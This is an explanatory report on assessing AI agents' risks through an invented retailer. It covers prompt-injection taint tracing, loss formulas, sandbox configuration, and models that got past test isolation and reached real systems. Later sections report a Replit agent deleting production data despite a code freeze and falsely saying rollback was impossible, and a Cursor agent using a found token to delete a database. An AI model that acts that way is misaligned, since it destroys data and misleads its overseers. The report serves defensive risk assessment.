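ARC also deals poorly with risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact. Khoo and colleagues class these as residual risks, which remain after the team has applied its controls. But the records agent in the email attack could leak the customer list through just such an interaction, with each tool working as intended.

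### Following untrusted data

Threat modelling is better suited to finding such combinations, because it starts from what an attacker would do. The analyst writes out specific sequences of actions that could compromise the system. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to the agency's guidelines on securing AI systems, recommends mapping an agent's workflows to find the points that an attacker could exploit. IMDA refers readers to the addendum for guidance on taint tracing, a method that follows untrusted data through the system. The analyst marks data from outsiders as tainted, marks everything it influences as tainted too, and looks for places where tainted data can affect an important action. For the retailer, one trace might run as follows:

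1. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction. The records agent calls `read_message`, which puts the instruction into its conversation.
2. Everything the model writes from then on counts as tainted, because nobody can tell which text influenced it.
3. The agent calls `update_customer` and saves the instruction in the delivery address.
4. The payments agent calls `read_order`, which returns the order with its delivery address, so its conversation is now tainted as well.
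5. The payments agent calls `issue_refund`, and an outsider may have influenced the amount.

A list of risk factors could miss this route. IMDA's example of low exposure is an agent that can access only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted internal teams. An assessor could rate the retailer's order system the same way because it is internal, even though some of its text came from customers. Tracing the route also shows where to block it. If the software accepts only addresses that match an official postal list, the instruction never reaches the database.

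Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is very complex, especially for developers without security training, and that its controls rely heavily on human oversight. They are promoting an alternative, ARC, but their complaint about complexity is fair for a company whose agents share dozens of tools. Taint tracing also finds only the harm that untrusted data can cause. It would miss the risk that a payments agent might misread a genuine invoice, whereas ARC includes failures of the agent itself. The retailer could use ARC's register to list each agent's risks, then trace how outsiders' text could pass from one agent to another.

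### Expected loss and maximum loss

Where an organisation can put rough numbers on its risks, it can calculate an expected yearly loss:

```text
E = n × p × (1 − d) × s
```

- **E** is the average loss per year.
- **n** is the number of actions the agent takes in a year.
- **p** is the failure rate, the share of those actions that go wrong.
- **d** is the share of failures that someone or something catches or undoes in time.
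- **s** is the average cost of each remaining failure.

Of IMDA's factors, autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside text mainly affect p, reversibility affects d, and the domain and the sensitivity of the data affect s. For example, an agent might perform 100,000 actions a year, of which one in 1,000 fails. If checks catch 90% of the failures and each remaining failure costs £20, the expected loss is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × £20 = £200 a year.

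The maximum loss from a single incident is a separate calculation:

```text
M = r × t × L      or C, if C is smaller
```

- **M** is the most the organisation can lose before someone stops the agent.
- **r** is the fastest rate at which the agent can act.
- **t** is the longest time it could run before someone stops it.
- **L** is the largest loss that one action can cause.
- **C** is any cap that the agent cannot exceed, such as a daily spending limit.

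Suppose the same agent can perform 20 actions a minute, staff need up to an hour to notice a problem and stop it, and no action can lose more than £20. The maximum loss is 20 × 60 × £20 = £24,000, or 120 times the expected loss for a year. A cap would limit the loss to £5,000, say, however badly the model behaved. The calculation has to use the agent's top speed because a malfunctioning agent may work much faster than usual. It also has to count the time until the agent actually stops, which could be well after a restart if an injected instruction is still in its memory.

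The expected loss can be misleading because an agent's failures are often related. In the example, an average of 100 actions a year fail before any checks. If the failures are independent, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of years. But the same average could come from a bug that appears in one year out of ten and spoils 1,000 actions before anyone notices. The formula gives the same result in both cases. In the second case, a company that estimated p from a single year's logs would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

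Related failures also make d less reliable. A check that catches 90% of unrelated mistakes won't necessarily catch 900 of 1,000 identical ones. If it misses the first, it will probably miss them all, and the bad year would then cost 1,000 × £20 = £20,000.

An injected instruction can repeat in the same way, and the attacker chooses what it does. The average harm from past failures is a poor guide to an attack designed to make each call as harmful as the permissions allow. Even without an attacker, one early error can spread. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. It adds that agents act so fast that an unauthorised action may cause harm before oversight detects it.

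A change in the safeguards can also make old estimates unreliable. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt when a task becomes riskier. It took 157 records of agents using tools and created variations that each changed one aspect of the risk, such as how many people an action would affect or whether anyone could reverse it. Twenty models each produced the next thought and action, which a panel of language models judged as safe or unsafe. When the variation removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe.

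That figure doesn't necessarily mean the models behaved more recklessly, because an action that is safe when a confirmation screen will follow can be unsafe when it takes effect at once. A model that does the same thing in both cases will fail the second. But the figure suggests that a company that removes a check shouldn't expect its agent to become more careful. The test covered only unintended harm in written scenarios, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in real deployments.

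The retailer can use the expected loss to decide whether an agent saves more than it costs, and the maximum loss to decide whether the business could survive the most damage the agent could do in an hour. The maximum loss is usually easier to estimate because it depends on limits the retailer can set or test, whereas the expected loss requires an estimate of p, which depends on how the model will behave.

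### What a million tool calls look like

Companies rarely publish figures that would fit these formulas, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how risky agents' actions are in general. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores ranged from low for agents that appeared to be following explicit instructions to high for those operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

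Most clusters had low risk scores, while autonomy varied more widely. Among the examples Anthropic gives, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Claude's assessments of the individual calls also produced three headline figures:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
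- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The last figure is a small proportion, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Most irreversible actions presumably do what the user wanted, so it isn't a failure rate. The 80% can't be used as d in the formula, because a safeguard may fail to catch an agent's mistakes.

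All these figures depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic compared the classifications with internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the customers' data. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also says that the risk scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting individually, which weakens its conclusion that the vast majority of actions are low-risk. Some of the comparisons are odd too, such as autonomous cryptocurrency trading scoring 2.2 for risk while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 3.6.

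One possible explanation is that Claude thought some of the trades were simulated. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts, including the riskiest cluster it lists, were security tests. Those tests could make the results look too risky by adding alarming actions that harmed nobody, but simulated trades could also make them look too safe by adding harmless examples of an action that could lose money in production. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so the sample may miss some unusual and dangerous deployments.

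The biggest limitation for judging action spaces is that Anthropic couldn't link separate API requests into sessions. Claude had the instructions and conversation behind each call, but Anthropic couldn't track how calls combined over time. In the attack on the records agent, each customer lookup would probably count as low-risk and reversible, and only the final email would stand out. Scoring calls one at a time will understate the risk of such sequences. Long tasks also contribute more calls than short ones, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the sample, so the averages are relatively weak evidence about agents that handle customer records or payments.

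Complete sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how supervision changes with experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right for programmers, who can test code before releasing it, but interrupting a payment helps only if it happens before the money is sent.

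## What can go wrong when an agent only runs code in an isolated environment?

The analysis agent's action space depends almost entirely on how the retailer builds its sandbox, because `run_code` accepts any program the model can write. The code runs in that sandbox on a copy of the order data, which makes the agent look like the safest of the retailer's three.

### How a sandbox limits code

A sandbox combines several restrictions, each of which limits a different kind of harm. Suppose a manager asks which products customers return most often, and the model writes a Python script, `analyse.py`, to find out. The retailer's software could run the script with Docker, a widely used program for running code in isolated units known as containers:

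```text
docker run --rm \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --user 1000 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/orders-copy,dst=/data,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/run-311,dst=/out \
  --network none \
  --memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  analysis-image timeout 600 python /out/analyse.py
```

A program normally has all the rights of the user who started it, so it can open their files and stop their other programs. Inside the container, the script can access only its own processes and the files Docker gives it. It runs as an ordinary user instead of an administrator, and `--read-only` stops it from changing the container's system files. These restrictions protect the rest of the server from a script that reads, alters or deletes the wrong files.

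The operating system has to enforce the isolated environment's restrictions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the software around the model can check a command before it runs, but can't control programs that the command starts. The operating system's restrictions cover those programs too.

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a script that counts returns needs only some of them. A system-call filter can block every call that isn't on its list, which leaves harmful code with fewer ways to exploit a bug in the kernel. Docker applies such a filter by default.

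A filter can also stop code from contacting other programs on the same machine, some of which have far more rights than the sandbox. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives a program access to the whole machine. Claude Code's filter for such channels is optional on Linux. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks these channels by default, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*.

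Containers on a server normally share its kernel, so one serious flaw in the kernel could let code in a container take over the server. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA therefore recommends virtual machines for agents, and says the extra delay is often modest compared with the time the model takes to respond. It places gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program before they reach the server's kernel, between containers and virtual machines. The choice matters most when the server holds something else worth attacking. If the retailer runs the sandbox on the same server as its payment software, a kernel flaw could expose both.

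The two `--mount` options connect folders on the server to the container. The script can read the copied orders but not change them. Apart from temporary files, it can write only to a folder that the software created for this run. A mounted folder is a deliberate gap in the isolation, so the choice of folders determines how much data a bad script could expose or destroy. If someone mistakenly mounted the live order files with write access, the script could delete real orders even if the rest of the sandbox was secure.

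The `--network none` option cuts the script off from every other computer. The script then can't send out what it has read, and an attacker can't send it new commands. Some tasks need a network, for example to download a software library, so developers often allow a short list of sites. They send all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each request against the list. Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site but by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can therefore let data leak.

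File and network restrictions depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, file isolation is meant to stop an agent from modifying sensitive system files after a prompt injection. An agent that could modify them might gain network access by altering a program that runs outside the sandbox. Conversely, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it could read.

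The limits on memory, processors and the number of processes keep a badly written script from slowing down everything else on the server, and `timeout 600` stops the script after ten minutes. These measures limit cost and disruption but do little to prevent theft, because copying a customer list takes seconds. That may be why NVIDIA's guidance, which is mainly about prompt injection, doesn't include them among its controls.

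Finally, `--rm` deletes the container when the script finishes. If the retailer kept a sandbox for months, it would fill up with old data, scripts and perhaps passwords, all of which an attacker could find in a single break-in. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, such as weekly for a virtual machine. Deletion also removes anything that an injected instruction left in the container to affect later runs. However, the folder at `/out` is on the server and remains after the container is deleted, so the retailer has to delete it separately.

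### What programming tools allow by default

The retailer can choose all these settings itself. Programmers often use the sandbox that comes with their tool instead, and its default settings may be looser than security specialists advise:

| Restriction | NVIDIA's advice | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Zed's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files outside the project | Block all but what the task needs | Allows most of the computer, including files that hold credentials | Allows most of the computer |
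| Writing files outside the project | Block | Blocks, except for a temporary folder | Blocks, except for a temporary folder |
| Changing files that configure tools or run automatically | Block any change by the agent to its own configuration | Blocks a built-in list of such files | Blocks changes to the internal files of Git, a program that tracks versions of code |
| Contacting a new site | Block, or ask every time | Usually asks the user, who can allow the site permanently | Asks the user, who can allow the site permanently |
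| Kernel | Separate from the host computer's | Shared on macOS and Linux | Shared on macOS and Linux |

The two tools follow NVIDIA's advice much more closely in limiting what an agent can write than in limiting what it can read. Their defaults protect the computer from damage, but preventing a leak depends on the network rules and the user's approvals. A programmer who permanently approves a site for one harmless download also approves it for any later command, including one that an attacker has influenced. NVIDIA objects to remembered approvals for this reason.

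Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name the files and settings they want to protect. But it offers a way to use a credential without revealing it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, replaces it with the real value only when the request goes to an approved site. The agent can still misuse the credential on that site, but it can't copy the real value and use it elsewhere.

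A "sandbox" may also isolate only one tool rather than the whole agent. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands, while the tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules. MCP servers on the user's computer also run outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic offers a way to isolate the whole program, but the user has to set it up.

Some agents run without a sandbox although their users may think they have one. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless someone has changed a setting to make it exit instead. On Linux, Zed may also run a command without isolation when its sandbox can't start, though it shows a warning in the tool's output. These defaults let a programmer keep working, but an agent that works overnight with nobody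 reading the warnings is safer if it refuses to run without a sandbox.

### Four conditions for containing harm

The statement in the January version of IMDA's framework that sandboxed tools "cannot affect any other system" can't be wrong as a definition, since a tool that did affect another system would fall outside the category. But a company that applies the description to a product labelled "sandbox" needs to check four conditions:

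1. The sandbox contains no live credentials, meaning ones that a production system would accept.
2. The code has no open network connection.
3. The sandbox contains no sensitive data.
4. No other system uses the output automatically.

The third condition goes slightly beyond IMDA's wording, because a leak can occur without changing any other system. It still belongs on the list because people are likely to read "cannot affect any other system" as "harmless".

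The analysis agent fails the third condition because the copied orders include customers' names, addresses and delivery notes. Suppose the retailer removes these and keeps only the products, dates, prices and returns. The agent then meets all four conditions, and the worst a malicious script could do is waste computing time and give the manager a wrong answer. The retailer then relaxes one condition at a time.

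#### A live credential

A developer might leave the password for the live order database in the settings that the sandbox copies from the server. The script can't log in to anything without a network, but the password could still appear in its output and then be copied into a report or a log that more people can read.

Now suppose a manager wants up-to-date figures, so the developer lets the sandbox connect to the order database and nothing else. If the script logs in with a read-only account, it can read every current order. If it logs in with the website's account, it can also change or cancel orders. The agent's only tool is still `run_code`, but it can now do more than the records agent, whose tool can change only three fields. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task requires, preferably as short-lived tokens.

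#### An open network

The retailer removes the password but gives the script unrestricted internet access so that it can download libraries. There are no customer details to steal, but the script can send requests to anyone, and the recipients will see that they came from the retailer. A faulty script could overload a supplier's website. The script can also download web pages and pass their contents to the model, which gives outsiders another way to inject instructions.

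The agent may also be able to reach other computers inside the company, some of which might accept any request from the internal network. An open network can also break the first condition, because many cloud providers run an internal service that gives credentials to programs on their machines. Claude Code's proxy guards against this by refusing to connect when an approved site's name points to that service or back to the user's own computer.

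#### Sensitive data

The retailer closes the network again and restores the names, addresses and delivery notes so that managers can ask about individual customers. The script can read all of it but can't send it anywhere directly, so the data can leave only in the answer. A manager might ask for a spreadsheet of returned kettles and forward it to the manufacturer without noticing a second sheet that lists the customers. The software could reduce this risk by checking the output for personal details or by returning only totals.

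The delivery notes also contain text that outsiders wrote, so an attacker could use them to try to get the script to include such a sheet. The attack would still depend on someone forwarding the sheet to the right place, which makes it much less reliable than one over an open network.

#### Automatic use of the output

In the last variation, the retailer removes the personal data again but connects the agent's list of frequently returned products to the website, which stops selling everything on the list. The script still runs only in the sandbox, but a second program with its own credentials reads the script's output and changes a production system. A mistake in the script could take the retailer's best-selling products off sale overnight, much like the invented inventory figure in IMDA's supply-chain example.

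Programming agents can break this condition even if nobody decides to connect two systems. Zed warns that an agent can write a file inside the project, where it has permission to write, and that a program outside the sandbox may later run that file. This can happen when the programmer next builds the project or when the editor analyses the code in the background. NVIDIA's ban on changes to the agent's configuration files addresses part of the problem, but an agent that writes software has to be able to change most of the other files.

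The four conditions are not equally important. A password or customer list in the sandbox is dangerous mainly if someone passes the output on when the network is closed, but when it is open, a script could use the password or send out the list within seconds. Automatic use of the output is dangerous regardless of the network rules, because the harmful data leaves by a route the company built on purpose. If the retailer has time to check only two things, it should check what the sandbox can connect to and which systems read its output.

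### When an isolated environment isn't isolated

A company can also be wrong about whether its sandbox meets the conditions, as two leading AI companies found in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic believed had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials among what was accessed.

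The isolation failed for different reasons. Anthropic's test environments had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran them, whereas OpenAI had controls but its models got past them. A company can find an open connection by testing for it, and Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests and monitor the logs during them. Testing is less useful against a flaw in the controls that nobody knows about. To guard against such a flaw, the company needs a second barrier, and it needs to keep as little as possible within reach of an agent that gets past the first.

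These incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary sandboxes fail. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But the tests instructed the models to break into computer systems, and the models ran without some of the usual safeguards. An agent that counts returned kettles would get such instructions only from an attacker. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advised companies on the disclosures, concludes that two cases don't establish an industry pattern but show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

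How long the problem went unnoticed is more worrying for other companies. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. A retailer with a small technical team would probably take at least as long to find that its sandbox had an open connection.

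The retailer can test its sandbox with a short script that tries to open a public website, read a file outside the mounted folders and change the copied orders. All three attempts should fail. The retailer should run the script through the agent's `run_code` tool, because a command that an engineer types directly may run under different rules. Anthropic gives the same advice for Claude Code, where commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. Repeating the test after every settings change would catch a connection that someone opened for a quick repair and forgot to close.

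### Harms that remain when the isolation works

Even a perfect sandbox only limits what the code can reach; it doesn't make the results correct. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

Suppose the retailer sold 2,000 kettles last year and customers returned 100 of them, a return rate of 5%. The returns file has three lines for each returned kettle, recording the customer's request, the parcel's arrival and the refund. A script that counts every line as a return will report 300 returns, a rate of 15%. If the manager drops every product with a rate above 10%, and the retailer makes £6 on each kettle, it will lose about £12,000 a year in profit. No file or network rule could have prevented this, because the loss came from a decision the manager was entitled to make.

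The figure is dangerous partly because it is plausible. The manager would have immediately questioned a return rate of 150%. Running the same question again may not help, since the model could make the same mistake twice. Comparing the result with a number from another source, such as the warehouse's count of 100 returned kettles, would be a better check. The software should also save the script with the answer so that someone can see how the agent calculated it.

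An attacker could cause this kind of error deliberately. If the copied orders still included delivery notes, a rival manufacturer could order a kettle and write an instruction in the note that makes the agent exaggerate the return rate. The rival would gain from the manager's decision without stealing anything or getting the agent out of the sandbox.

Code can also do harm after someone takes it out of the sandbox. IMDA lists flawed code among the mistakes an agent can make, and notes that it can create security vulnerabilities. A script that is safe to run on a copy of the data may also do damage when run on the original. For example, the analysis agent might write a script that deletes rows that look like duplicates before counting orders. An employee then schedules it to run every night on the live database. When a customer places two separate orders for the same lamp on the same day,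 the script deletes one of them, and the customer receives only one lamp.

The script hasn't changed, but it now runs with a login that can delete real orders. No warning appeared in the sandbox because deleting rows from a temporary copy was allowed and harmless. A successful sandbox run therefore isn't enough evidence that the code is safe, and someone has to review what the code would do with its new permissions. Zed likewise advises programmers to review an agent's changes before saving them to the project's history, and describes its sandbox as one of several layers of protection.

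The smallest of the remaining harms is wasted computing. With two processors at an invented price of 6p per processor-hour, a script that runs for the full ten minutes costs 2 × 1/6 × 6p = 2p. But the time limit applies to each run, and an agent that keeps rewriting a failing script could start another run each time one stops. A thousand runs, spread over several parallel tasks, would cost £20. If using the model to write each new version costs 5p, the retailer would pay another £50, and the sandbox's limits don't apply to this cost because the model runs outside it. The retailer needs a separate limit, in the software that runs the agent loop, on the number of attempts and the total spent on each question.

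## What changes when an agent can alter customer records?

The analysis agent's wrong answers harm nobody until a person or program uses them. The records agent's mistakes take effect sooner, because the warehouse, couriers and marketing team already act on whatever the customer database contains.

### Harms of reading and harms of writing

An agent that reads personal data can disclose it, and a disclosure is permanent because nobody can take a phone number back from a stranger who has copied it. An agent that writes data can introduce errors, delete records or make them unavailable to the people who need them. The retailer can often repair this damage if someone notices it and the old values still exist.

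Even an agent that only reads records can do damage. For example, a badly written search through every order could slow the database until the website stops working. Changing a record can also disclose data. If an injected instruction makes the records agent replace a customer's email address with an attacker's, the website will send her order confirmations and password-reset links to the attacker, who can then take over her account. The agent doesn't need a tool for sending email, because the website sends these messages.

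*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep customer records confidential. The researchers work at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store such records. They filled two practice systems with 83,670 invented records, then asked agents for information the agents should refuse to give, such as another customer's order details or an unpublished pricing strategy. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an explicit rule to refuse, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini, which refused most often, still failed to refuse in more than a third of cases.

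All nine models are at least a year old, so current ones may do much better. The agents in the test had access to everything they were supposed to keep secret, whereas the retailer could limit `find_customer` to the record of the customer writing in.

### Five kinds of change

The records agent can only update existing records. An agent with wider database access could also create or delete records, change many at once, or alter the database's structure. Errors differ in how soon people notice them and how hard they are to undo.

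When an agent creates a record, the usual error is a duplicate. Suppose a customer registered as "Annemarie Kerr" and signs a later message "Anne-Marie". The agent finds no match and creates a second record. She may notice when she logs in and can't find an old order, or a program that searches for similar names may find the pair. The duplicate is easy to delete on the first day, but once both records have orders attached, someone has to merge them and decide which address and preferences to keep.

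A mistaken update is harder to spot because a wrong value can look just like a right one. The software can reject an address that doesn't exist, but it will accept a real address where someone else lives. Often only the customer can tell that the address is wrong. Correcting the entry requires knowing the old value, which an ordinary database table doesn't keep after an update.

People tend to notice a deletion when they next need the record and find it missing, which could be months later for a customer who shops once a year. A database may also be set to delete related rows, so that removing a customer also removes her orders and refunds. To undo this, the retailer needs a copy of all the deleted data.

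In a bulk change, one command alters every record that meets a condition. If the condition is too broad or missing, the command can change the whole table. The database returns the number of rows changed, so software that checks this number can catch the error immediately. Otherwise, staff may notice a sudden jump in a total, such as the number of customers without a phone number. An agent can also wrongly change many records without a bulk command. If the records agent misunderstands a rule and calls `update_customer` 300 times overnight, each call changes only one row, so none looks unusual.

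A schema change alters the structure of the data, such as the names and types of its columns. If an agent renames a column, programs that use the old name fail at once, and an engineer can change it back. Changing a column's type can do damage that is harder to notice. If an agent converts phone numbers from text to whole numbers, 0113 496 0000 becomes 1134960000. Converting the column back to text doesn't restore the leading zero, and the retailer can't tell which of its foreign customers' numbers started with a zero.

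### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose customer C-20417 writes, "Please send the lamp to my sister at 9 Hill Road, York." She means only this order, but the records agent saves her sister's address as her permanent delivery address. The address is genuine, so it passes every check.

| Day | What happens | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent saves the York address | The tool reports success |
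| Tuesday | A nightly job copies the address to the billing and marketing systems | The systems now agree with one another |
| Wednesday | The lamp arrives in York | That is where the customer wanted it |
| Thursday | The marketing team sends its address list to a printer for the new catalogue | The list contains thousands of addresses |
| Friday | The customer orders a kettle, and its parcel and invoice go to York | She expects to wait a few days |
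| Next Tuesday | The customer asks where her kettle is | |

By then the error is eight days old, and comparing the retailer's systems wouldn't reveal it, because they all hold the same wrong address. Correcting the customer database doesn't bring back the kettle or change the printer's list. The retailer could have found the mistake on Monday by messaging her that her permanent address had changed. When a customer's email address is changed, that message should go to the old address, so that it reaches the real customer if an attacker requested the change.

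Suppose the retailer adds marketing consent to the fields that `update_customer` can change. A customer complains about receiving four emails about one delivery, and the agent records that she refuses all marketing. The retailer loses some sales to her, but she is unlikely to complain about newsletters that don't arrive, so the error could last for years. Recording consent from someone who refused it is easier to notice but worse, because the retailer will email that person against their wishes in its next campaign.

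### What a restored backup loses

A backup is a copy of the database at one moment, so restoring it removes every change made since then, including the valid ones. Suppose the retailer makes a backup early on Sunday, the agent wrongly changes 300 addresses on Monday night, and staff find out on Thursday. Since the backup, customers have placed 1,400 orders, 90 have corrected their own details and 25 have withdrawn consent to marketing. Restoring the backup would repair the 300 addresses. It would also bring back the errors that 90 customers had corrected, put 25 people back on the mailing list and delete the 1,400 orders, although the card processor would still have the payments for them.

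Some databases can return to any moment, including the minute before the agent started. That saves Sunday's and Monday's changes, but the retailer still loses every change made from Monday night to Thursday. A better option is to load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the 300 old addresses. To do that, the retailer has to know which 300 customer records the agent changed and which of those customers have since changed their own addresses.

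### Two companies whose agents deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it. The agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports, citing Lemkin's posts. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

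Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable. The agent therefore had write access to live data when its work needed only test data. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model rather than a limit on its permissions, since the agent could still delete the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones to prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

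Lemkin got the data back. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible, but he later posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean he started the rollback himself. He told the magazine that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text. A company that needs to know whether it can recover lost data should check the database and the backups rather than ask the agent.

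Replit's rollback has the same drawback as restoring a backup. Its documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin was running an experiment, but a shop that had kept taking orders would have lost those placed after the point it rolled back to.

A second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the production database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token stored on the user's computer. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from any program with that token.

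Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. In a statement reproduced by The Daily WTF, he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab concedes that the token covered the whole account and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious. The token therefore allowed a deletion that neither Crane nor, apparently, Railway had meant to permit.

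Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that Railway kept them on the same volume (storage unit) as the live data, so one request removed both. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere in case of disasters. PocketOS couldn't restore its data by itself and started rebuilding what it could by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data.

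Both accounts come from people with something to defend, and both concern coding agents with far more access than the retailer's records agent, which cannot delete anything. They show how little monitoring can achieve when a single action can delete everything, but not how often agents destroy data. In the formula for maximum loss, L, the size of the largest action, was the entire database, so PocketOS had suffered the maximum loss before anyone could have pressed a stop button.

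### How often do agents change the right record correctly?

Most of the records agent's work consists of small changes. The closest test of that work is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is set in an invented online shop and an invented airline. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a bottle or change an address. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the agent has seven tools that change it and eight that don't. The tools enforce some rules of the agent's written policy, and the agent has to follow the rest on its own.

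When a τ-bench conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information she needed. This scoring is objective and allows any wording, but an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by making a change before the customer has confirmed it. Every failure also scores zero, whether the agent fails to change an order or cancels the wrong one, though the second failure would cost a real shop more. The failure rate on τ-bench is therefore not the p in the expected-loss formula.

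In 2024 the best-known model of the time, GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Current models do better, but Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found two faults in the test while they were adapting it into Japanese. About 10% of the shop and airline tasks were invalid. For example, some didn't tell the simulated customer which of several cards to use, so the agent could pass only if it happened to choose the expected one. The scoring software also discarded attempts in which the model repeatedly gave an empty or malformed response, when it should have counted them as failures. The scores for the shop show how much this matters:

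| Model | English, original scoring | English, corrected scoring | Japanese, corrected scoring and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.3% | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.0% | 82.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

Under the original scoring, a retailer could have chosen the tiny Qwen3.5-4B, expecting it to match GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's low Japanese score is partly an artifact of an instruction about data formats, which led it to send customers code instead of sentences.

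Even the corrected scores don't measure the agent alone. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 81.6% on the Japanese shop tasks, failing 63 of 342 attempts. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the test. If that judgement is right, the agent's mistakes caused about 7% of attempts to fail.

#### Succeeding every time

A company needs an agent that handles the same kind of request correctly every time, so Yao and colleagues also measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

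```text
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 50%.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, and independent attempts, has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is also 90%. Both agents have about a 43% chance of handling eight randomly chosen requests without a failure. With the second agent, though, the retailer can find the kind of request that always fails and send it to a person, whereas the first agent's random failures could affect any customer.

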